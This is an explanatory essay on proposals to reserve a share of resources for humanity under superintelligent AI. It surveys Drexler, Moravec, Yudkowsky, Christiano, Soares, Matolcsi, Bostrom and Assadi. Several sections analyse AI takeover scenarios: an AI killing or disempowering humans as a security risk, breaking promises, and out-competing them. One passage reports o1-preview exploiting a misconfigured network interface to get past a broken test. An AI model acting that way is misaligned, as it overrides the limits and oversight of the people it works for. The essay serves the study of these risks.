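# A guaranteed share of resources for humanity under superintelligent AI

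## What would humanity hold a share of, and how large would it be?

A guaranteed share of resources for humanity is a proposed safeguard for a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems control most matter and energy. A rule would reserve the share for people and bind even AI systems much more powerful than humans. The share could be the Earth, a portion of the Sun's light, a block of wealth, or a fraction of everything that a civilization starting from Earth ever reaches in space. Most versions concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a society of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. If such a system stopped respecting the rule, people could not take the share back by force.

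The proposal is a fallback in case alignment researchers only partly succeed. If they fully succeeded in building AI systems whose goals agree with human values, there would be little reason to reserve resources for humanity. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that partial success is a likely outcome of present AI development. AI systems trained on human writing may pick up at least a slight regard for humanity. Once they have an overwhelming advantage, keeping people alive and comfortable takes a trivial part of what they own, so even slight regard is enough. In this outcome, called permanent disempowerment, people live on, perhaps very well, but never control more than a tiny part of the available resources.

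The essay acknowledges that its argument depends heavily on AI systems having a slight regard for human welfare. One reader replied that this balance is fragile, since a little less regard leads to extinction and a little more leads to real power-sharing. A guarantee would fix the size of humanity's small share in advance, so that it did not depend on how AI systems later weighed human welfare.

### Four forms of share

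A "share" can mean at least four things, and the differences only appear once total resources start to grow. They could grow enormously, because an AI-run industry that began on Earth might build a Dyson swarm (a shell of collectors that captures most of a star's light) and then build more around other stars.

A fixed amount is a set quantity of resources, such as the Earth or the whole solar system. Suppose people hold the solar system while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars. People would keep everything they started with, but their share of the settled total would fall from 100% to about one part in 250 billion. Someone who wants a safe planet to live on would lose nothing, but someone who wants human choices to shape the galaxy would lose almost all of that influence.

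Humanity's share could be a fixed fraction of a resource that already exists. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a short sketch from 2026, would give each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's power output. Anyone could run solar collectors for free up to their own share, but would have to rent other people's shares to collect more. Owners would post their prices in a shared database, which would match each collector operator to the cheapest share still unclaimed. The rent would provide an income for people who can no longer earn a living in a space-based economy. The scheme is modeled on Alaska's payments to residents from its oil.

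The sketch acknowledges that charging rent on sunlight too early would slow down an industry that benefits everyone, since almost all sunlight currently goes to waste. The scheme also applies only within the solar system, so a company that moved to Alpha Centauri would owe nothing. The author thinks this is probably good, because it would encourage people to settle other stars. But it also means that, although the share is defined as a fraction, each person would hold a fixed amount from the day of the division onward, because the Sun's output does not rise with the economy.

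A fixed fraction of everything settled grows as settlement spreads. A one per cent share would start as one per cent of the solar system, reach 2.5 billion stars once settlers had filled the Milky Way, and keep growing as they moved beyond it. No other form of share guarantees both growth and a constant proportion. It is probably also the hardest to enforce, because resources must be set aside again at every new settlement, light-years from anyone who might object.

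Humanity could instead own a share of wealth, most simply through company shares. A shareholder has a claim on a firm's profits and property, rather than on a particular planet or beam of light. If the firm expands into space, the claim grows with it, without any need for a treaty dividing up the stars. But no rule fixes the proportion of total wealth that shareholders own. Their proportion would shrink unless their holdings grew at least as fast as everyone else's, after accounting for what they spend and any new shares the firm issues to others.

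### Sizes, from sunlight to galaxies

How generous a share looks depends on the total it is measured against. Earth receives roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The planet blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius (6,371 km), and the light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun (about 150 million km). Earth's share is the ratio of these areas, R²/(4d²).

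By mass, the Earth is a much larger share, about three millionths of the solar system. Nearly all the rest is the Sun. A builder who wants to keep the Sun burning has to exclude its mass, and the Earth is then about one part in 450 of the remaining material.

| What people might hold | What it is part of | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that strikes the Earth | The Sun's total output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
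| One person's portion in *Splitting the Sun Equally* | The Sun's total output | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Earth | Mass of the solar system | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Sun | Stars in the Milky Way | One of roughly 10¹¹ |
| The Milky Way | Galaxies within reach of very fast probes | One of about 4 billion |
| The Milky Way | Ordinary matter in the reachable universe | One part in about 20 billion |

The two sunlight rows show that proposals that sound alike can differ greatly in size. If nine billion people split the Sun's output equally, each would get about a quarter of all the light that falls on the Earth, or roughly two thousand times the power that the whole world economy uses today. A guarantee of "the Earth and its sunlight" would give humanity as a whole only about as much sunlight as four people would get under that split. Reserving the Earth's light would therefore take less than a billionth of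 the Sun's output from whoever wants the rest, though it is disputed whether a superintelligence would give up even that.

### The reachable universe

The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that travellers from Earth could still get to. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and the expansion has already carried many galaxies out of reach for good. The outer limit of the reachable universe is the event horizon, which the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. With standard values for the expansion rate and the density of matter, this is about 16.5 billion light-years. Astronomers can see some galaxies beyond that limit because their old light still arrives, but nobody on Earth will ever see those galaxies as they are now.

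Spacecraft are slower than light, so the practical count depends on how fast they go. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked what a civilization could launch using only machines that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Their design is a self-copying probe. A 30-gram payload lands on an asteroid or planet in another galaxy and builds whatever it needs from local material, including more probes. Most of the launch mass is there for braking on arrival:

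- a fission rocket of 35 tonnes can stop from half the speed of light
- a fusion rocket of 15 tonnes can stop from 80%
- an antimatter rocket of 5 kilograms can stop from 99%

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that about six hours of the Sun's energy could start the colonization of the entire reachable universe. The paper describes its fission figures as the least conservative part of the design, because a small drop in fuel efficiency sharply reduces the probe's ability to brake.

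A forum summary of the paper, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, gives the resulting counts as 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. The counts rise steeply with speed because volume grows with the cube of distance. The highest figure is the source of the "4 billion galaxies" often cited in discussions of the long-term future.

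The other common figure, 20 billion, is the amount of ordinary matter in the reachable universe divided by the amount in the Milky Way. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from their different boundaries. A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands, so by a rough calculation a probe launched at 99% of light speed covers only 86% of the distance that light would. Cubing that gives 64% of the volume, so extending the galaxy count to the full horizon would raise it to around 6.5 billion. The remaining factor of three arises because much of the universe's ordinary matter is thin gas between galaxies, which a galaxy count leaves out.

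Reachable resources can be validly measured in galaxies or in matter, but the size of a promised share depends on which measure is used. One per cent of the reachable galaxies is about 41 million galaxies, while one per cent of the reachable matter is as much as 200 million Milky Ways contain. If all the reachable galaxies were split equally among the 8 billion or so people now alive, each person would get about half a galaxy. Splitting all the reachable matter equally would give each person about two and a half Milky Ways' worth.

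Both are best read as upper limits. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* allows for alien civilizations that claim some of the same territory. Distance also limits contact. Settlers within a group of galaxies held together by gravity will be able to communicate for trillions of years, but those who travel far enough will permanently lose contact with home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) examines this problem and cites Toby Ord's *The edges of our universe* (2021), which studies the boundaries themselves. An owner who stays on Earth could hold title to a galaxy near the horizon but would never receive anything from it.

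Our understanding of the physics could also change. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) bases its settlement timeline on today's standard cosmology and warns that a revision could alter the picture dramatically. A revision could also remove a limit on what humanity can reach, because an event horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates, and would disappear if the acceleration died away. This uncertainty about the total is a reason to state a long-run share as a fraction.

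### Early versions: Drexler and Moravec

Writers were proposing shares of this kind decades before current AI systems existed. The engineer K. Eric Drexler included a plan for dividing up space in an endnote to *Engines of Creation*, a book on nanotechnology first published in 1986. He expected self-replicating machines to make people enormously rich, but he thought exponential growth would eventually outstrip any stock of resources, so somebody would have to decide who owned what.

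Drexler favoured dividing the universe's unowned resources once, equally among all people, with permanent and transferable title. Parents would then provide for children out of their own shares. He considered letting people claim whatever they reached and put to use, as homesteaders claimed land, but rejected this because one person could claim everything unowned by releasing a replicator to rework it. He also rejected equal ownership with constant redistribution, arguing that any group that kept multiplying would absorb what everyone else had saved, and living standards would sink to the minimum at which the group could still reproduce.

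He wanted an agreed date for this, which he called Inheritance Day, and suggested April 12, 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty after the first space shuttle's. To deter people from rushing to have children first, he added that if anyone found a way to raise human reproduction rates tenfold before then, the division would apply retroactively from April 12 of the preceding year. The date passed without a division. He left lawyers to decide what "equal division" would mean in practice, which is a large omission because some of the property is nearby and some is billions of light-years away.

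Drexler's plan treats other people, not AI systems, as the rival claimants to space. It relies on "active shields", automated defences designed so that they cannot serve as weapons, to protect owners from theft. Finney (2001), in *Re: Land rights*, an email that discusses the proposal, doubted that owners could enforce their claims. He accepted Coase's theorem, which holds that the initial allocation of property does not affect how efficiently people end up using it, provided they can trade freely. But he pointed out that homesteading has a practical advantage, because a homesteader is on the spot to notice trespassers and an owner on Earth with title to a distant star is not.

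The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, came closer to the present version because he worried about people whose labour nobody needs. He expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. Robot industries would then produce everything and employ almost no one, and money would accumulate in them because robots do not buy goods. Under existing law, shareholders would keep collecting dividends after the last worker had gone, "unless they sell out", as Moravec put it. Everyone else would need another way to receive some of the proceeds.

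Moravec described two ways to give people a claim on wealth or income. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested in the early 1980s that all citizens receive stock in trusts that own the automated industries. Moravec himself suggested that the government tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. He also reserved a fixed amount, the Earth, for people who remained within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted to become something more powerful would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave, with a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

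Moravec gave more thought to enforcement than most later writers have. Only humans would have the vote. Legislators would write something like the whole body of corporate law into the character of each robot company, so that the companies would have no wish to cheat. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against rogue ones. He thought people could take only a limited amount, because communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies elsewhere.

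The arrangement gets weaker with distance. Moravec expected that companies in space, once cut off from their parent firms, would rewrite themselves without direction from human voters, and that their built-in laws would matter less and less. He also expected space to develop faster than Earth. Humans would therefore keep one planet while the economy around it grew, and the companies in space would become both stronger and less bound by the laws that protect Earth. He proposed extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the defenders would stay on Earth, where development is slower and taxes are heavy, so it is hard to see why they would keep up.

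### Quantity, holder and enforcer

Any guarantee has to specify how much it reserves, for whom, and who enforces it. Both the early proposals and newer ones leave gaps on each point.

A share defined as "the Earth" leaves unclear whether humanity also gets the sunlight that keeps the planet from freezing. *Splitting the Sun Equally* notes that its scheme gives no special protection to light on its way to Earth, and suggests heavy fees for anyone who casts a shadow on an inhabited world. A share stated as a fraction also needs a defined unit and a rule for whether the holder gets near or distant galaxies.

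The share could belong to humanity as a single body, to each person alive on a certain date, or to every person who is ever born. Digital minds, which run on computers, make the choice harder because someone with enough hardware could in principle copy them quickly. Storing the copies would take little space. Armstrong and Sandberg put the connections in a human brain at around 100 terabytes, and on their figures for the densest imaginable storage medium, a diamond of about 130 grams could hold a record of everyone now alive. If each copy counts as a person and every person gets an equal portion, one individual could run a million copies, collect a million portions, and then archive the copies. *Splitting the Sun Equally* raises this problem but does not solve it.

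A guarantee to "humanity" in general has the opposite weakness, because it names no particular person. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines the future of humanity as all the developments and minds that originate in present civilization, which need not include any biological humans. A comment on the essay allows that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now living die and restart the species later from genetic data and internet archives. That would arguably honour a promise to preserve humanity, but not a promise to give each living person a portion.

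A state can protect its citizens' property because it is stronger than any thief. Moravec's voters and Drexler's owners both relied on machines continuing to serve them. Where superintelligent systems hold nearly all the power, a rule constraining them works only if some of them enforce it or all of them have been built with the goal of following it.

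## What would a human share cost a superintelligence, and why might it pay?

A superintelligence that nobody can compel will leave humans a share only if it has its own reasons to. In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, disputed the common assumption that it would leave humans a share because doing so would take so little of its resources.

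Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little energy by doing so. The Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and an AI that built a Dyson swarm would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77.18. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he has no reason to, so he doesn't.

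Some people thought that even an AI with no regard for humans would leave them alone, because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has no reason to give up even a small share of resources unless it wants people to survive. An AI that did want this would hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

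This refutes the argument from size. To conclude that the Earth would go dark, Yudkowsky must also assume that the AI wants all the light, has nothing to gain from trading with humans, and does not care about them even slightly.

### Would an AI want all the light?

A single superintelligence with an unlimited use for energy would be enough to deprive humanity of its share, if nothing stopped it. Yudkowsky expects one mainly because a company whose AI settled for a single solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. If that company gave up, a competitor would continue. He also argues that a mind with many goals probably has at least one that more energy would always help it achieve. Even an AI that tried to minimize its own effort might build a more ambitious successor, if that were the easiest way to achieve its goals.

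His example from a real system is a 2024 hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into a server. A bug kept the server from starting, so the model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the server with a command that printed the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model seek unlimited resources, because the goal was small and definite.

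### Could humans pay for their sunlight?

Comparative advantage is the usual economic reason for expecting the strong to trade with the weak. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 of both. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it spends 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

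The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and keeps its land, so it compares trade only with no trade and leaves out the option of taking the land. Once there were cars, a horse's work was not always worth as much as the hay it ate, and horses lost their place in the economy.

Human labour could end up in the same position. The researcher Carl Shulman says in an interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, that a human body uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses 20. Computers as efficient as the brain could therefore run five minds on one person's power, and the minds could work all 8,760 hours of the year. That is about 22 times as much labour as a person working 2,000 hours a year provides from the same energy, before counting any difference in skill.

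Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that the AI is choosing between trade and force, and that force has drawbacks too. People would fight back, and an AI that preyed on weaker parties might alarm other AIs and have to break property laws they relied on. The atoms in human bodies are also worth very little, because raw materials are plentiful. I think this reply works well against the idea that an AI would kill people for their atoms, but less well against the threat of a Dyson swarm, which would freeze the Earth without an invasion.

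How much an AI would lose by using force against humans also depends on how quickly AI systems pull ahead. If a single system developed microscopic self-copying machines within weeks, it would lose almost nothing to human resistance. If such technology arrived gradually and spread widely, people would have time to build defences.

Humans could try to make a deal with an AI while they still had something to offer, in return for a share later. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the AI would break the deal, because it is unlikely to have anything like a human sense of honour and would have no practical reason to keep its word once it was superintelligent and nobody could punish it.

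### How far would slight care go?

If an AI cares about humans at all, it matters a great deal that their share would be so small. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. If he gave $77 at a time to random causes, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could fund. Humanity's share would therefore depend on whether an AI chose humanity as one of its causes.

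In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considered an AI completely indifferent to people. It would use the Sun and the biosphere for whatever it wanted, and everyone would die as a side effect. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that complete indifference is unlikely. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed everyone.

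Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that few minds would be completely indifferent to the civilization that created them.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved version of them, just as people with enough power might preserve nature but redesign wild animals to suffer less. He counts this as death for the original humans. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence values, so both positions rest on guesses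 about how values form.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* illustrates a weaker motive an AI could have by imagining that a civilization of intelligent octopuses already existed. Most people would not want it to die out or suffer, even if they weren't fond of octopuses, as long as protecting it took almost no resources and was completely safe. A commenter on Soares's essay describes a similar motive as respect for the boundaries of beings who already exist. An AI with this motive might never have chosen to create humans, but it would avoid violating their boundaries.

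Humans have a mixed record with other species. They pay to protect endangered animals and set aside national parks. One commenter guessed that Earth's share of the solar system's planetary mass is no larger than parks' share of Earth's land. Others objected that parks tend to occupy land of little economic value, and that humans have driven many species extinct. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* answers that most species in danger today are expensive to save, and that farm animals suffer because farmers find them useful. It argues that a superintelligence would have no use for humans and could protect them with almost none of its resources. That is a fair answer if protection would take so few resources, which is less clear in the first few years.

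### Why sparing the Earth costs more at the start

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the fraction of the Sun's output that a finished Dyson swarm would keep losing by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. An AI that has just taken control has no Dyson swarm, and its factories are on Earth. It has to decide whether to keep the planet habitable while it builds everything else.

An AI trying to settle the universe loses galaxies by waiting, because cosmic expansion carries some out of reach every year. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, the loss is more than half a million stars a minute.

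| What the AI gives up | Rough share of what it could reach |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, permanently | 10⁻³⁰ |
| The whole solar system | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One year's delay, if aliens are expanding towards us | 10⁻⁸ |

The last row is Matolcsi's estimate, which assumes that the nearest expanding civilization is at least 100 million light-years away. On these figures, a month's delay loses more than 10¹⁹ times as much as the Earth's sunlight, though this is still a tiny fraction of the total. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI down by about a month rather than a year, which fits his estimate of what an AI would gain by killing humans. Matolcsi adds that a sensible AI might wait anyway, to make sure that its probes and successors would keep pursuing its goals, and that it could build its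 industrial base on Mars.

Burning the biosphere for fuel would save an AI time only until it had large solar collectors in space. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, the Sun takes less than half a millisecond to put out as much energy as the entire biosphere contains.

Waste heat is probably a bigger problem. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and if machines produced too much of it, the Earth would become uninhabitable. Shulman puts human energy use today at around 10¹³ watts. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and he suggests that the Earth might sustain the use of 5% or 10% of that. Even the lower figure is a thousand times today's use, or about ten doublings. If a machine economy doubled every three or four months,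 it would reach that limit in about three years.

Shulman expects industry to move off the planet as it nears the limit, since the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy and cooling capacity. But an AI would have to restrict its factories on Earth to keep the planet habitable while its industry in space was still small. Christiano thought rapid industrialization wrecking the climate was a more plausible danger to people than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun.

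Competition could make a short delay matter far more. Going a few days faster gains AI systems as a group almost nothing, but it could decide which of two warring AIs ends up with most of the universe. Christiano considered this the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares gives this less weight because he expects one AI to win quickly.

Humans would also be a security risk. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares argues that killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent it. Shulman replied that several superintelligent police for each human would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep that human alive. That seems right for an established society of AIs. But a new AI that was short of hardware and still at risk of being shut down might not have police to spare.

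For these reasons, it is only modestly reassuring that sparing humans would take few resources in the long run, though extinction isn't certain. Christiano agreed that it would take few resources, but still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. Another commenter on the same essay first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then revised this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that more than half would die.

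### Cheaper ways to keep humanity

An AI with only a slight regard for humans would look for the way to satisfy it that gave up the least. One suggestion in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that the AI could scan everyone, convert the Earth to industrial use at once, and later run people as digital minds or rebuild their bodies. This would avoid most of the delay, and the AI would not have to worry about heat or human rivals.

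It is unclear whether the people scanned would have survived. One participant in that discussion said that an approximate reconstruction of himself would be more like a twin brother than a continuation of him. Letting everyone die and restarting the species from archives would take even fewer resources. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that preferred simulations for research, powered them with a few square kilometres of solar collectors, and reset the humans to 1999.

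Keeping people physically alive also takes more resources as the AI uses up the Earth. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival. That might be enough while the Earth still provided air, food and a stable climate. Once the AI had started taking the planet apart, these would be complex manufactured goods that a dollar could not buy. A guarantee that relied on the AI caring slightly about people would therefore need to explicitly protect living people in their physical bodies, and to take effect before the dismantling began.

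### Bargaining across possible outcomes

Humans who have lost control of AI have nothing to offer in exchange for their survival. Matolcsi proposes that the resources come from humans in another possible outcome, who succeeded in aligning AI and may own galaxies.

Suppose a future humanity has built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the reachable universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of civilizations that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool the AIs inside. If a simulated AI takes over but spares the humans and modifies itself to leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to test whether it is in a simulation before modifying itself, it gets at most a server to run on.

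An AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has to consider both possibilities. By sparing the Earth, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. If p is the probability that it is in such a simulation, its expected gain from sparing the Earth exceeds its expected loss when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). A larger reward would lower the threshold.

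Matolcsi accepts that delay could make the AI lose much more than one planet. If aliens are also expanding, he estimates that it would lose up to one part in a hundred million of the resources it could reach for each year of delay. He thinks enough people would contribute for humanity to offer one part in ten million, which would still be ten times the AI's loss from a one-year delay.

Matolcsi describes the scheme as a form of acausal trade. The parties cannot communicate or affect each other, but each does its part because it predicts the other will. The winners give up planets they could have filled with good lives, so someone who only wants to maximize total welfare should refuse. He sees it more like insurance, and would gladly give up a few planets in a good future to keep his friends and their children alive in a bad one.

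Soares had already criticized simpler versions of the idea. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he doubts that humanity succeeds in enough possible futures to compensate for those in which it fails. Someone can think humanity has a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of possible futures. The outcome may already be nearly certain, and the 20% may only reflect our ignorance of what it will be.

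Soares imagines that success depends on 75 quantum coin flips all landing the right way, so only one future in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², contains winners. The reachable universe has about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so if the winners spent everything they had, they could buy about a hundredth of a star for each losing future. Buying an Earth-mass planet for each one would take less, but still about one part in 3,500 of all their matter, before any compensation for delay.

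Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He also sees no reason to count only futures that branch off from today. A human civilization that diverged from ours two hundred years ago could make the same offer, and the real AI would only have to believe that some such civilization had succeeded. Soares also objected that winners would not know which goal to devote resources to, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Simulations largely solve this problem, because the simulators can observe what each AI wants.

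Whether the winners would honor the trade is less certain. Matolcsi wanted to commit in advance because he suspected that, after a million safe years, he would no longer think the trade worthwhile. A commenter replied that such a promise would not bind a future self who disagreed, just as a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books does not bind him as an adult.

An AI that won could also run simulations that reward young AIs for killing everyone. If AIs win much more often than humans do, they could run many more of these simulations than humans could. The commenter who raised this expected the number of simulations to cancel out, leaving humans with a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning. Nobody knows whether that share would support people for a billion years or for one. Matolcsi claims only that the scheme is a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills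 literally everyone above 80%, and he warns that an AI in a hurry to seize power could still kill many people.

An AI might also worry about powers other than future humans. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) argues that very advanced civilizations, simulators or other powerful beings probably exist somewhere, and that they may share norms. A superintelligence would then have self-interested as well as moral reasons to be a good citizen among them. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly suggested that an AI could spare humans, using few resources, to show other AIs that it could be trusted. Another replied that killing a party too weak to retaliate is little evidence of how an AI would treat its equals.

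Such norms might let each civilization use some resources for its own purposes, or they might give more weight to civilizations with more power or energy. Bostrom does not claim that they would favour humans, and he warns that it could be wrong to focus only on human welfare or to insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences.

### Reserving a galaxy on moral grounds

Some moral theories would also leave humans with nothing if an AI followed them strictly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that the morally best outcome is to turn all available matter into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. This would include human bodies, since their atoms could produce more pleasure as hedonium. He suggested keeping a small reserve for humans, such as the Milky Way, and using everything else for hedonium.

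The reserve would be one of about four billion reachable galaxies, so the moral project would lose 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources. That is close to the fraction of the Sun's output that would pass through Yudkowsky's gap, but humans would get a hundred billion stars instead of the light falling on one planet.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), which considers digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They suggested that giving 99.99% of resources to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans would be about 99.99% as good as the best option for someone who wants to maximize total welfare, and perhaps 90% as good as the best option from an ordinary human perspective.

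The first figure follows if welfare rises in proportion to resources. The second depends on how quickly extra resources stop improving human lives. The reachable stars produce roughly 10³⁴ times as much power as humanity uses today, so if each tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step of value, owning all of them would be worth 34 steps. A share of 0.01%, or about 400,000 galaxies, would be worth four steps fewer. That is 30 of the 34 steps, or 88%, which is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. The Milky Way alone would be worth about 72%.

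| Division | For total welfare | For humans, on the tenfold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Close to 0% | 100% |
| Everything to digital minds | 100% | 0% |
| 99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans | 99.99% | 88% |

This explains why people with very different moral views could all rate the split highly. Someone who weighted both columns equally would score either extreme at about 50% and the split at 94%. The split is also a natural settlement between two groups that could otherwise fight, since each would get most of what it wanted.

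If the value of a human future grows in proportion to its resources, the split would achieve only 0.01% of the possible value. So small a share would also be a grave loss by the argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. A strict maximizer of total welfare would reject the split too, because it could produce more welfare with all the resources than with 99.99% of them. Like an AI that wanted paperclips, it would close the gap in its Dyson swarm to get more of what it values. The split is only likely if the people who set the AI's goals choose it in advance, or if the AI itself gives weight to more than one moral view.

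## Would existing property rights survive?

People already own land, companies and savings. If AI systems continued to respect that property after becoming far more powerful than humans, humanity would keep a share of resources without anyone having to design one. In Moravec's scenario, shareholders who live on dividends from robot companies would depend on AI systems respecting their ownership.

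The economist Robin Hanson made the general case in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared humans in an economy run by much more capable machines to retirees. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mainly need the people around them to obey the law and leave their savings alone, and can manage without sharing those people's values. Hanson thought humans would be safe if AIs used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves, since AIs would then have their own reasons to keep that law strong.

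Relying on an AI's self-interest to preserve property rights requires less of AI developers than alignment does. The AI would not have to care about people at all, as long as it stood to lose from a world in which the strong take what they want.

### A convention that many owners rely on

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay Guive Assadi last edited in January 2026, treats property as a convention that solves a coordination problem. If everyone agrees on who controls what, nobody has to search for an empty house to sleep in each night, and a restaurant owner who keeps the profits has a reason to clean the floors. Owners only need to expect that others will keep to the convention, even if they dislike each other or are unequal in strength.

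Assadi's main example is Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Each of roughly 340 million people would get about $3,000 from the proceeds. Assadi accepts that this doesn't happen partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that everyone else would wonder whether their state was next. They would work and invest less, and there would soon be less to buy with the $3,000.

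As evidence, Guive Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalized industry, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the policy cannot explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone. If AIs took property only from humans, the narrower question would be whether owners panic when a group they don't belong to loses everything.

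Assadi proposes giving AIs with persistent goals, which he thinks the models of early 2026 lacked, the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts. Humans would no longer own these AIs but would keep land, data centres and shares in companies. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips could then take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would still prefer to own everything, but unlike an AI with no legal standing, it would have savings to lose if a revolt failed. It would therefore have to compare the paperclips it could buy with those it could expect from revolting.

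He adds that paying AIs wages would give companies a commercial reason to work on alignment, because a company could recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to pay it back.

### Owners who produce nothing

The comparison with Alaska weakens once humans have no useful work to do. Alaskans contribute to the American economy, could do some damage to an invader, and are similar enough to other Americans that anyone can imagine being in their place. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, suggested that AIs could adopt a simple rule of protecting only those who contribute. AIs that work would have little to fear from this rule because it would protect them.

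Assadi answers that AIs will lose their jobs too. He imagines three types of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. When humans stop being useful, the type A AIs are still working. But if AI progress continues, they will eventually become as obsolete as humans, while still owning whatever they have saved. If they have helped establish that idle owners lose their property, they will lose theirs. Any AI that expects to become obsolete therefore has a reason to protect the property of idle owners, including humans. Assadi also speculates that some AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth.

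Filan wondered whether upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete. Developers can log everything an AI trained on and inspect its artificial neurons, which is much harder with a human brain. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, and the two agreed that a digital copy of a human mind would have many of the same advantages. This would do little to help people who wanted to stay biological.

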